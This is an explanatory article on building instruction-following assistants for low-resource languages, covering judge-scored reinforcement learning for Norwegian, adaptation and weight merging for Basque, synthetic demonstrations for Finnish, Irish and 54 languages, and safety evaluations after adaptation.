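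This approach could suit a language with few demonstrations, but it used 41 million tokens of documents, more than a quarter as many as in all the Chichewa project's web text. A team could generate the documents in English and hope that what the model learns carries over to Chichewa, or generate them in Chichewa with a model that may write it badly.

### Whose judgement the student learns

The main objection to all of these methods is that the student learns the judge's mistakes and cultural assumptions along with the principles. For example, under one of the 2022 principles, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, so the judge has to decide what counts as polite.

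Anthropic's own experience supports the part about mistakes. When Kutasov and colleagues used Claude's regular reward model to select training examples, they got worse results than with a judge model given specific instructions about the fault. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging proper behaviour in such situations. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 write the advice data instead of the more capable Opus 4, because Opus was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove.

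Such faults can be hard to detect if related models write the training data and grade the outcome. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured student models trained on data from the judge or a related model, especially if the students were smaller or the questions were subjective. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judge models trained on another model's verdicts similarly ranked that model's answers too highly. A team working on a small language that relies on one strong model for everything could get excellent scores mostly because the judge is related to the model it grades.

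The evidence on culture is less direct, because it concerns the values models express rather than what a judge passes on. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) argues that safety measures carry the norms of their mostly Western developers into models. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites research that found a Western bias even when people prompted models in non-Western languages. In *Fluent but Foreign* (2025), six models built for Indian languages matched Indian values and practices no better than global models, and changing the prompts helped little.

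But some of the apparent bias may come from how researchers measure it. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also found that models cluster near Western populations on a well-known map of values. These included an Arabic model and three Chinese ones, which is odd if the mix of training data is the cause. The paper attributes more of the clustering to the test, which consists of ten survey questions in English.

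Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) reply to the objection in *Living constitutions*. They argue that human preference data also carries the biases of the people who supplied it, and that nobody can identify those biases from the labels, whereas people can inspect a written principle and argue about it. This is a good defence of writing the principles down, and it applies to InstructGPT's 40 contractors as much as to anyone. But it doesn't cover how the judge interprets the principles, which is as hard to inspect as a contractor's taste. More specific principles would leave the judge less room for interpretation.

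### Principles for a small language

Bai and colleagues picked their principles ad hoc and recommended adapting them to the place where people will use the model. For example, when a parent asks about a toddler's fever, a judge model trained mostly on American and European advice might approve an answer that recommends only fluids, rest and watching for warning signs. In Malawi, where malaria is common, a good answer would also recommend getting the child tested promptly. A Malawian nurse could write that principle in one sentence, in English or Chichewa.

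*Apertus* (2025), a Swiss open model for many languages, is the closest large attempt. Its developers used a charter of 11 articles that had won approval in a public survey. They gathered 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects and had Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, score answers from 1 to 9 for agreement with the charter. Even deciding which prompts were controversial was difficult. The automatic classifier matched volunteers' labels 73% of the time, and pairs of volunteers agreed on only 66% of items.

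*Apertus* also covers Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers. Its SFT data included some 46,000 Romansh examples, but these taught translation, vocabulary and the differences between regional varieties. The controversial prompts came from existing international collections, so any effect of the charter on answers in Romansh would probably have to carry over from more widely spoken languages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) kept a charter stage for its smaller model and published the judge's instructions, so outsiders can at least check its criteria.

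In Denmark, Beltoft and colleagues propose that citizens help write and revise a national constitution for AI. The constitution would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and keep the minority's wording beside the majority's. In a computer simulation, the process remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deciding committee acted in good faith. They have not trained a model on such a document.

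There seems to be no published experiment in which a model was trained using principles written in a low-resource language and native speakers then judged its answers. The language of the principles may matter less than how well the models can read and write the target language. Rewriting answers requires a model that writes the language well, because every clumsy revision becomes a demonstration. A model that only compares answers needs to read the language, so a team might keep the judge and drop the rewriting, as the Norwegian project did.

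## Norwegian: training on the model's own answers with an imperfect judge

Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo wanted a Norwegian assistant that wrote like a native speaker. They trained the model on its own answers, using a second model's scores to decide which ones to encourage. Most teams without demonstrations in their own language translate English ones, but training on translations tends to make a model sound foreign. Native speakers preferred the Oslo model to one trained on translations, even though the scoring model wrote poor Norwegian.

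### Three stages

The first stage was continued pretraining. In earlier work, members of the group had trained Mistral Nemo 12B, an open base model, further on Norwegian text. The resulting base model, NorMistral 11B, wrote good Norwegian but had not learned to answer requests.

The second stage was a single pass over LIMA's 1,000 English demonstrations, which took only 31 training steps. It taught the model the question-and-answer format, but it also made the model likely to answer in English when given a short Norwegian prompt such as "Beskriv Eurovision" (describe Eurovision).

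The third stage was on-policy reinforcement learning. The prompts came from No Robots, a collection of about 10,000 English prompts with human-written answers. A translation model translated the prompts into Norwegian. At each step the model received 128 prompts and wrote eight answers to each. A judge model then read the Norwegian prompt, the English reference answer from No Robots, and one of the eight answers. It assessed, in English, the answer's correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, and scored it from 1 to 10.

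The judge's instructions capped the score for any English reply to a Norwegian user at 2 points. After 50 steps, the model always answered in Norwegian. The instructions also mentioned tone and readability, but did not tell the judge to look for unnatural Norwegian.

### Turning scores into training

The scores enter training in the same way as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An answer's advantage, A_i, is its score minus the average of its group of eight, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a Norwegian parent asks about a toddler's fever, and the judge gives these invented scores:

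| Answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One in English | 2 | −2.0 |
| Two that leave out the warning signs | 5 and 5 | −0.5 each |
| One that is correct but rambling | 6 | 0 |
| Two that are correct and clear | 7 and 7 | +0.5 each |
| Two that also say when to call a doctor | 8 and 8 | +1.0 each |

The mean is 6. The squared differences from it add up to 28, and dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2. Training then lowers the loss

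−(1/L) Σ A_i log π(y_i | x)

where y_i is answer i, x is the prompt, and L is the total number of tokens in all eight answers. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Dividing each answer's term by its own length would soften the penalty on every word of a long, bad answer, so the method divides by the length of the whole group.

A judge that is always one point too generous produces the same advantages, because only differences within the group count. Random errors are a bigger problem. If seven answers get a 6 and an equally good one happens to get a 7, that answer has an advantage of 2.47, more than any answer in the table.

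The method also includes a penalty for drifting away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. At each position in an answer, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

Σ_w π(w) log( π(w) / π_ref(w) )

The sum runs over every token w that could come next, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the frozen earlier copy. The penalty is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the earlier copy gave two words a 50% chance each and the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the penalty is 0.37. Samuel and colleagues multiplied the penalty by 0.01, so the pull towards the earlier model is weak. They computed it over the whole vocabulary because an estimate from only the words the model chose is much noisier.

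### What five native speakers preferred

The main experiment compared three models derived from Mistral Nemo's base model. The first went through the three stages above, with Mistral's instruction-tuned version of Nemo as its judge. The second started from the same stage-two model but then went through SFT on machine-translated No Robots answers. The third was the judge itself.

Five native speakers, all master's students in computing or language technology, compared the models' answers to 100 Norwegian prompts. Each prompt had three pairings, making 300 pairs, and judging them took each student 15 to 20 hours. The students were told to choose the more fluent answer or call the pair equal, ignoring accuracy and completeness. A tie counted as half a win for each model.

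The reinforcement-learning model had a win rate of 67.5% against the translated-SFT model and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo. The annotators found both answers equally fluent in about a third of the comparisons with the translated-SFT model. If those were the only ties, and each counted as half a win, the reinforcement-learning model was better about half the time and worse about one time in six. That is a clear advantage, but someone might need to read several answers to notice it.

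The larger gap, with Mistral Nemo, is weaker evidence about the training method. Mistral Nemo never had the extra Norwegian pretraining, and the translated-SFT model also beat it, in 87.5% of comparisons, so most of the gap probably comes from the base model.

### How a judge can write worse than the model it trains

Human evaluation was too expensive for further experiments, so Samuel and colleagues trained an automatic fluency scorer. It learned to prefer corrected sentences from language learners' essays to the originals, and authentic Norwegian sentences to versions translated into English and back. When the annotators agreed on a winner, the scorer picked the same one 85.5% of the time. The scorer is built on NorMistral, so it might favour text typical of that model, but its agreement with the annotators makes a large bias unlikely.

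They then repeated the training with eight different judges. "Understanding" in this table is accuracy on Norwegian reading-comprehension questions, and fluency is the automatic score out of 100:

| Judge | Judge's understanding | Judge's fluency | Fluency of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.6 | 39.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 91.7 | 43.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.0 | 50.7 | 92.9 |
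| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 62.8 | 92.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.5 | 67.0 | 92.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.3 | 70.9 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 90.0 | 83.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 84.2 | 93.5 |

The judges' fluency ranged from 39 to 84, while the trained models all scored between 92 and 94. The correlation between the two is 0.067, which is uncertain with only eight judges, but the narrow range of the trained models' scores is convincing enough on its own that the judge's fluency made little difference.

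This works because the trained model never sees a sentence the judge has written. The judge only scores the model's own answers, and training makes those with higher scores more likely. If all eight answers are in good Norwegian, even a clumsy judge can only choose among good Norwegian. SFT on another model's answers, by contrast, trains the model to imitate every odd phrase in them. Judging is also easier than writing, just as many people can follow a lecture in a language they speak badly.

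Samuel and colleagues point out that the method preserves fluency from pretraining but can't create it. A base model that often writes awkward sentences would give the judge awkward candidates, and the judge might score them highly.

All eight judges also understood Norwegian well, scoring between 86 and 92. They differed much more in how well they wrote Norwegian than in how well they understood it, so the experiment can't show what happens when a judge misunderstands the answers.

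### What translated answers do to a model

Many projects for smaller languages train models on translated text. *EstLLM* (2026), for example, describes an Estonian model trained on 766,000 demonstrations, a mixture of English data and expert-written, translated and model-generated Estonian. The Norwegian experiments give some idea of how much training on translated text harms a model.

Translating the 1,000 LIMA demonstrations into Norwegian before the second stage, with nothing else changed, lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0, even though all of the reinforcement learning came afterwards. This drop is larger than the variation between judges. Translation should have helped, since the model would no longer learn to answer in English. Two passes over the English version gave 93.2 and four gave 92.8, but these smaller differences are within the variation between judges.

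Translation quality also matters. After SFT on translated No Robots answers, models scored between 68.2 with a small, older translation system and 85.7 with the best available one. Even the highest of these scores was well below the score from on-policy training.

The mistakes are often subtle. One answer from the translated-SFT model began by saying that Eurovision was, "based on its origin", an annual music competition. Norwegian writers seldom open a sentence that way. Another answer said the contest took place "på en natt i mai", copying the "on" in English "on a night in May", where Norwegian uses no preposition.

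Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, found the same effect in Swedish with a different kind of test. The test material was pairs of sentences, such as two ways to say "I enjoy drawing": the natural "Jag tycker om att rita" and the literal "Jag njuter av att rita". A model passes if it gives the natural sentence the higher probability per token. Kunz tested a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that had continued its pretraining on Scandinavian text, before and after instruction tuning on machine-translated data:

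| The model prefers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Swedish to a literal translation | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| A real idiom to an altered one | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| The right word to a learner's wrong word | 90.2% | 87.5% |
| A correct sentence to one with a word moved or missing | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The first row is based on 134 pairs, so the model went from 110 correct to 80. Two much smaller models fell to 50%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model's grammar barely suffered, so a team that checked only for grammatical errors would conclude that the translated data had done no harm. The loss came early in tuning, so using fewer translated examples may not prevent it.

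Translation may not be the only cause. The study had no comparison with instruction data by Swedish writers, and Kunz suspects that the data's formal, technical style also pushed the model away from everyday phrasing. The Norwegian test with LIMA gives clearer evidence about the effect of translation, because the same demonstrations did less damage in English.

Literal translation can also change a phrase's meaning. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "get well soon", which sounds like an order when translated word for word into Swedish.

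### How little data was there?

The method used no demonstrations or preference labels in Norwegian, but it did use about 11,000 human-written English answers, counting LIMA and the No Robots references, and a strong translation system for the prompts. Translated prompts are less harmful than translated answers because the model isn't trained to reproduce them, though they still reflect what English speakers thought to ask.

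The reference answers may have helped the most. A judge given a correct English answer can check whether a Norwegian answer means roughly the same, which is much easier than knowing the subject. Samuel and colleagues report no test without references, so we don't know how well the judges would have done without them. An English reference also contains assumptions. If the reference for the fever question leaves out malaria, a judge could treat advice to get tested for it in a Malawian answer as a digression and mark the answer down.

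Finally, the project started with a base model that already wrote fluent Norwegian. For most languages, building such a model would be the larger part of the work, and Chichewa is far from having one.

Safety was one of the judge's five criteria, and the judge was instructed to mark down needless moralising as well as harmful content. Whether this had any effect is unknown, because Samuel and colleagues measured fluency, reading comprehension and writing, but not how the model responds to harmful requests. A safety criterion can teach refusal only if some training prompts invite harm and some of the eight answers to them are refusals. Otherwise all eight get similar marks for safety, and the advantages come from something else. The only refusals in the second stage were the few in LIMA, which were in English.

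### When the judge barely knows the language

For a language such as Igbo or Yoruba, the first question is what the judge gets wrong. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash with those of a human annotator on 1,238 answers. They agreed closely on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On two measures of content, kappa was only 0.11 and 0.10, and the judge's average scores were about ten times the annotator's.

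In Igbo, the judge was good at grading fluency but nearly useless at grading content. This is a problem for the Norwegian recipe, which gets fluency from the base model and relies on the judge for content. The Igbo questions were about culture, probably among the hardest for a model to grade, and the human scores came from a single annotator. Even so, *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tutoring answers in ten African languages. GPT-5.2's scores were closer to native speakers' scores on coherence and naturalness than on teaching quality or linguistic accuracy. There the judge was harsher than the people, so a team can't assume that judges are too generous and subtract a few points.

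A uniform bias would cancel out in the advantages, but inconsistent verdicts would still distort them, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges that effect whenever the eight answers are about equally good. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, cites a study of 25 languages in which the consistency of judges' verdicts averaged a kappa of about 0.3. Consistency was lowest in low-resource languages, and larger judges were not reliably more consistent. Eight of the 33 papers never compared their judge with human or reference labels, including three that graded text in low-resource languages.

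Using English instructions and training on graded examples can both improve a weak judge. The Oslo group had its judge read instructions and write evaluations in English, and Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) found in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* that this is usually the better choice. In Spanish and Basque, judges agreed more closely with reference scores when the grading rubric stayed in English. Training the judge on graded examples also helped. For small models scoring Basque answers, the average correlation with the reference scores rose from 0.57 to 0.77 after training on examples in all three languages. The graded examples were machine translations from English, so this approach still needs a decent translation system.

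Another improvement is to show the judge two answers at once. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties and tested how often judges identified the better answer or a tie. GPT-4.1 was right 42% of the time when it scored answers separately and 59% when it scored them side by side. The Norwegian judge scored each answer separately, so scoring them side by side may make it more accurate.

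Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge on the human ratings and used it as the reward for training a small model. Human raters found the model's answers better afterwards, but the gain measured by model raters was about 0.6 points larger on a five-point scale. A team that tracks progress with judge scores should expect them to overstate it.

A judge can't make up for a base model that hasn't learned the language. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes training a model to translate languages it had not learned. The model kept improving when the prompt included a dictionary, grammar notes and example translations. Without them, its performance stalled after about 50 steps, near its starting level, because it had no information about the language to build on.

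### Rewards that do without a judge

If the judge can't be trusted, the reward can come from something simpler. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, worked on Tibetan. They first ran SFT on 5,000 examples so that the model could produce usable text in the right script. For the reinforcement learning they used an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The reward was

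R = 1.5 × R_sim + 1.0 × R_lang

R_sim measures how close the answer's meaning is to that of a reference text. It is 0 up to a threshold and then rises to 1. R_lang is 1 if the answer keeps to the right language and 0 if it mixes languages. For example, if the threshold were 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 would give an R_sim of 0.5 and a total reward of 1.75, or 0.75 if the answer mixed in Chinese. Removing the language check from one version of the reward cut the average similarity from 0.62 to 0.23, as the model mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

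The results against SFT on all the data were mixed. For headlines, GPT-5.2 preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 51% of comparisons and the SFT model in 35%. For translation, it preferred the SFT model by 59% to 34%. The reinforcement-learning model kept more of its ability in Chinese after the translation training, scoring 47.0 on a reading test, compared with 41.8 for the SFT model. No Tibetan speakers evaluated the output, so the result for headlines depends on how well GPT-5.2 reads Tibetan.

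This approach also needs a reference text for every training example, about 90,000 of them for translation, so it suits a language with plenty of parallel text but few conversations. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) compares the output with the source text in the larger language, so not every example needs a reference. It also checks language, length and repetition, because a model can exploit a weak measure of meaning.

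When a program can check the answer, training requires neither reference answers nor a judge. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on puzzles and mathematics in 11 languages. Training in Swahili raised accuracy on Swahili versions of the training tasks by 32.2 percentage points on average, compared with 17.3 for training in English. They could reward a model for reasoning in a given language only if it sometimes did so already, and they set the minimum at 2.5% of its attempts. Some combinations of model and training language improved performance in that language but badly damaged it in others, which a team would miss if it tested only the training language.

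## Basque: building on a model that already follows instructions

The Norwegian project took a base model that wrote good Norwegian and taught it to be an assistant. A team can also start from an English-speaking assistant and teach it the new language. Sainz, Perez and colleagues tried both approaches for Basque in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), and starting from the assistant worked better. Basque has about a thousandth as much text in Common Crawl as English, which makes it low-resource by the 0.1% cut-off.

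### Demonstrations the model writes for itself

The team, at the University of the Basque Country, assumed access only to resources that exist or could be made for many languages of similar size. They had 4.3 million Basque documents, mostly news, Wikipedia and web pages, totaling about 3.5 billion tokens, or roughly 24 times as much as the Chichewa project's web text. They also had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's open Llama 3.1 models. They had no Basque demonstrations, and they avoided English demonstrations written by stronger commercial models because using them would have made it hard to tell whether an improvement came from the method or from the stronger model.

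Instead, the instruction-tuned Llama generated its own demonstrations using a technique called Magpie. Chat models learn from conversations in which a marker shows where the user's message begins. When the text ends at that marker, the model generates a user's message, such as a question about a toddler's fever, and then answers it. Short instructions placed before the marker steer it towards mathematics, code, arithmetic or translation. The team generated 4 million English demonstrations but used only 1 million, because models trained on all of them gave worse answers in a small in-house comparison.

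A Llama base model with extra Basque pretraining translated the demonstrations into Basque, guided by six human-corrected examples. The translations were mostly good but sometimes changed the task. In one case, a request to translate a sentence into English became a request to translate it into Basque.

### Eighteen models and 1,680 judges

Sainz and colleagues used three starting models: the Llama base model, the same model after continued pretraining on Basque, and the instruction-tuned Llama. They could train each on any combination of raw Basque text, English demonstrations and Basque demonstrations, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 possibilities. Removing those that repeated earlier training left 18 models with 8 billion parameters each, including the unmodified instruction-tuned Llama. Runs that used both raw text and demonstrations mixed them in a single stage.

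The team tested the models on 27 benchmarks, 14 in Basque, 9 in English and 4 in Spanish, covering reading, common sense, grammar, knowledge and mathematics. Almost all were multiple-choice, so they couldn't measure how well a model writes answers. To test that, the team opened a public website where any Basque speaker could type a prompt, read answers from two models, and pick the better one for content and for language. In 14 days, 1,680 people made 12,890 comparisons. Prizes for active users attracted some people who cared more about quantity than quality, and the organisers banned those they caught.

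The team used these choices to estimate a strength for each model. As with a reward model's scores, the chance that people prefer one model to another is σ of the difference between their strengths. The published score is 1000 plus 400 times the strength, so a model with a 100-point lead has a 56% chance of winning a comparison. The same lead would mean a 64% chance on the Elo scale from chess, which the scores are meant to resemble.

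### What made the difference

These are the overall scores of the models that trained on Basque text, each with a margin of error of roughly 15 points:

| Starting model | English demonstrations | Basque demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1017 | 985 | 1025 |
| Base, already pretrained on Basque | 1005 | 982 | 1022 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1038 | 1050 | 1050 |

The unmodified instruction-tuned Llama scored 722. Training it on Basque text and English demonstrations raised its score to 1038 and its average accuracy on the Basque benchmarks from 51.8% to 64.2%. Training it on Basque demonstrations without Basque text raised these only to 918 and 56.8%. Those demonstrations contained about 500 million tokens, so even a large amount of translated Basque was a poor substitute for ordinary Basque text. Models that had already been pretrained on the text gained little from training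 on it again.

Demonstrations mattered too. The instruction-tuned model scored 942 after training on Basque text alone, about 100 points less than with demonstrations, because it lost some of its ability to follow instructions while learning the language. This loss hardly showed in the benchmarks, where average accuracy was 62.7% without demonstrations and 64.2% with both English and Basque ones. Using both languages gave the best or joint best result from every starting model, which is why Sainz and colleagues call this the most robust choice. But the advantage over English alone was 8 to 17 points, about the size of the margin of error, so a team short of money could reasonably skip the translation.

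*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) also tested models in Basque. A base model adapted to Basque through language training alone averaged 2.98 out of 5 on plain requests and 3.99 when the prompt included a few example answers. The instruction-tuned version scored 4.57.

Starting from the instruction-tuned model was better for every choice of demonstrations, although the advantage was sometimes small. With both kinds of demonstrations, it led the base model by 25 points, which means about a 52% to 54% chance of winning. Both models had trained on the same text and demonstrations, so the base model evidently didn't learn from the million synthetic examples everything that the other had learned from Meta's much longer instruction training. Although adaptation improved the model's Basque, the version trained with English demonstrations got worse at grade-school mathematics, with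 its score falling from 87.2% to 81.2% in English and from 78.8% to 73.2% in Spanish.

Few teams could recruit 1,680 judges, so it is encouraging that the average Basque benchmark score ranked the models much as people did, with a correlation above 0.8. Tests originally written in Basque matched the human rankings most closely. English benchmark averages did not reliably predict them.

### Close to the commercial models of 2024

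Sainz and colleagues then adapted the 70-billion-parameter version of instruction-tuned Llama with Basque text and English demonstrations. It took about 16,000 hours of graphics-card time, eight times as much as the equivalent small model. They compared it with versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o from late 2024:

| | Llama 70B | Adapted Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
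| Average of nine Basque benchmarks | 68.1% | 77.5% | 85.5% | 81.5% |
| Knowledge of the Basque Country | 53.5% | 77.7% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Human score for language | not tested | 1083 | 1082 | 1093 |
| Human score overall | not tested | 1141 | 1153 | 1188 |

Basque speakers rated the adapted model's language as highly as that of the commercial models. GPT-4o's overall lead of 47 points means a 53% to 57% chance of winning. Newer models have overtaken all four, but the gain from adaptation is still informative, especially in local knowledge, where the unadapted 70B model did worse than the adapted 8B models.

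### Adding the difference between two models

This training has to be repeated whenever a better instruction-tuned model comes out. A cheaper method, called weight merging, treats instruction tuning as a set of changes to the base model's weights and adds those changes to a base model that has learned Basque:

new weight = adapted base + α × (instruction-tuned − original base)

The number α sets how much of the change to add, and is often 1. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model. Instruction tuning changes it to 0.47, and separately, continued pretraining of the base model on Basque changes it to 0.58. With α = 1, the merged weight is 0.58 + (0.47 − 0.50) = 0.55. Repeating this for every weight requires no training or demonstrations. If the developer releases a better instruction-tuned version of the same base model, the team only has to redo the arithmetic.

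The method assumes that learning a language and learning to follow instructions change the model in mostly separate ways. It should fail when both depend on the same weights. Suppose instruction tuning had lowered the weight from 0.50 to 0.20, and Basque pretraining had separately lowered it from 0.50 to 0.15. The merged value would be 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15, even though the weight was positive in both models. A model can probably tolerate a few such cases, but not many. The method also needs both the original base model and its instruction-tuned version, which rules out closed models.

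Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, tested this on Basque. They started with a model from their earlier project. In that project, Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024), in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages*, had trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 520 million words of Basque, mixed with some English, and then on machine-translated demonstrations and preferences. For DIPLomA they kept the Basque base model and replaced the later stages with the weight difference. Native speakers graded the answers to 100 ordinary requests and 100 harmful ones:

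| Model | Followed the instruction | Good Basque | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 15% | 37% | 7% |
| The same, after SFT on translated demonstrations | 45% | 58% | 23% |
| Basque base model, after SFT on translated demonstrations | 42% | 76% | 5% |
| Basque base model plus weight difference (DIPLomA) | 69% | 79% | 55% |

The merged model did better than both models trained on 261,000 translated demonstrations. It also kept most of its English ability, scoring 76% on following instructions, compared with 81% for the original Llama. The English text in the pretraining mix was essential for this. A version pretrained only on Basque did about as well in Basque but scored 10% in English.

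Setting α to 1 gave the best instruction following, but lowering it to 0.6 raised the share of answers in good Basque from 79% to 88%, so the full change seems to damage the language somewhat. By GPT-4o's grades, which usually matched the human graders', merging raised instruction following from 20% to 72% for the 8-billion-parameter model but only from 2% to 9% for the 1-billion-parameter model. The method also worked in Welsh (from 11% to 73%) and Swahili (from 12% to 61%), although only GPT-4o graded those answers and the tests were machine-translated.

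Later results are less favourable. Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, compared several ways of merging with the University of the Basque Country's own model, which had learned from text and demonstrations together. Their main method averages the models' weights. This is how it did for Llama 8B in Basque:

| | Unadapted | Merged | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
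| Benchmark accuracy | 49.3% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Translation into Basque (BLEU, out of 100) | 7.2 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Following precise instructions | 40.2% | 40.0% | 46.8% |

Merging improved the model's Basque but not its ability to follow instructions. Adding weight differences instead raised the instruction-following score to 50.7%, above joint training. In Galician, however, the same method scored 35.0%, far below the unadapted model's 58.7%. A more elaborate method left the model unable to translate into Galician or Catalan at all. Multiplying the weight differences by about 1.5 or more before adding them also made models collapse. Valero and colleagues found no method that was best in every case, and they advise testing each combination of language and model.

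The precise-instructions test may also explain why their gains look much smaller than DIPLomA's. In that test, a program checks things like required keywords and punctuation, which a model can get right even in bad Basque. DIPLomA's graders judged whether the whole answer was correct and readable.

Merging has had mixed results in other projects too. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025), it improved mathematics scores in Swahili and Urdu but lowered them in Galician. In *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, Zhou, Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between protecting a model's original abilities and improving its performance in the new language. For a team that already has an adapted base model, merging is still worth trying before any further training because it takes so little compute.

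### Finnish, Irish and 54 languages at once

Three other projects made demonstrations in the target language with the help of a model:

| Project | Source of the demonstrations | Tests on which it improved |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | About 4,400, translated by the model being trained | Automatic checks of instruction following |
| Irish | A 15,000-example English set, translated by Gemini | Grammar, topic classification and multiple-choice questions |
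| Kakugo | 34,000 to 50,000 per language, written or translated by a larger open model | Classification, questions and translation; conversation in three languages |

Zosa, Komulainen and Pyysalo (2025), in *Got Compute, but No Data*, trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter base model that had already seen 129 billion tokens of Finnish. They mixed English demonstrations with different amounts of translated Finnish:

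| Finnish demonstrations | Instructions followed | Answers in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4% | 47% |
| About 400 | 32.7% | 90% |
| About 4,400 | 34.5% | 96% |

Four hundred examples worked nearly as well as 4,000, but the model mainly learned to answer in Finnish. Instruction following barely changed, and it was lower with about 900 examples than with none, so the small differences are probably noise. These results come from a machine-translated test, with no human comparison of conversations. They also don't show how well 400 answers by Finnish writers would work, because all of the Finnish was translated.

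The Irish project used more outside help. *Qomhrá* (McInerney, Tran and colleagues, 2025) first compared how well commercial models write Irish. A native speaker chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while three judge models together ranked GPT-5 first. The researchers then used Gemini to translate the demonstrations. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, Qomhrá, answered 68% of multiple-choice questions in Irish correctly, compared with 39% for UCCIX, an earlier Irish model. But it was worse at translating into Irish, with a BLEU score of 11.7 compared with 33.3 for UCCIX. The researchers did not test how well Qomhrá holds a conversation, and these results are only weak evidence of that.

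They also had Gemini create 1,000 preference pairs by translating each answer from LIMA twice, once well and once deliberately badly. The native speaker agreed with the intended choice in 90 of 91 cases, which is unsurprising because the instructions asked for a very large contrast in quality. Such pairs may teach a model little about the subtler mistakes it makes. The researchers left preference training for later, so this hasn't been tested yet.

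In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) automated nearly the whole process with a program that needs only the name of a language. GPT-OSS 120B, a large open model, generates topics and situations, writes prompts in the language and answers them. It also writes tasks about real web pages and translates 15,000 English examples. They then train a 3-billion-parameter IBM model on the results. By their highest estimates, generating 50 million tokens costs $30 and five hours of training costs $6.50, so the total stays below $50 per language.

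Across 54 languages, accuracy rose by an average of 9.9 percentage points in reading comprehension and 8.8 in topic classification. Translation into these languages also improved. Scores for Chichewa, listed under its other name, Nyanja, rose on all four tests. Most scores fell for Telugu and Bengali, which the IBM model already handled fairly well.

To test conversation, three native speakers, one each for Galician, Javanese and Yoruba, compared the models' answers to 80 prompts. All three generally preferred the new model. They had co-authored the study, but didn't know which model had written which answer. For the other 51 languages, there is no direct evidence that the models converse better.

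Kakugo needed far more data than the Finnish project. With about 6.5 million tokens per language, the trained models were no better on average than the original, and large gains appeared only with 23 to 77 million tokens. A possible explanation is that Poro could already write Finnish and only had to learn when to use it, while the IBM model was still learning the languages from text generated by a larger model that could already write them.

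### Safety after adaptation

Only the first Basque study and DIPLomA ran dedicated safety tests after adaptation. Sainz and colleagues wrote 50 prompts about subjects such as drugs, self-harm and terrorism. Some were harmful and others only looked harmful. Three people checked the answers. These are the shares of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer:

| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
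| 8B, instruction-tuned, unadapted | 8% | 4% |
| 8B, adapted from the instruction-tuned model | 24% | 16% |
| 8B, adapted from the base model | 44% | 20% |
| 70B, instruction-tuned, unadapted | 20% | 8% |
| 70B, adapted from the instruction-tuned model | 4% | 4% |

Starting from the instruction-tuned model clearly preserved some safety training, since the version built on the base model did much worse in Basque. The models almost never refused harmless prompts. But judging by the percentages, the test had only about 25 harmful prompts, so the 70B model's improvement from 20% to 4% is a difference of four answers. The unadapted 8B model's low rate of harmful replies is also misleading, because the model often failed to understand the Basque requests and wrote incoherent but harmless replies.

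In DIPLomA, the same unadapted model looks extremely unsafe, with only 7% of its answers graded safe. The grading rules probably account for much of the difference. Sarasua and colleagues counted any partial help as unsafe, and they also used different prompts. They labelled incoherent answers "unassessable", so if the percentages count only answers labelled safe, gibberish lowers the score. For the same reason, DIPLomA's 55% doesn't mean that the other 45% of its answers were dangerous. But the merged model scored 94% in English, so most of its safety training survived the merge, although it didn't fully carry over to Basque.

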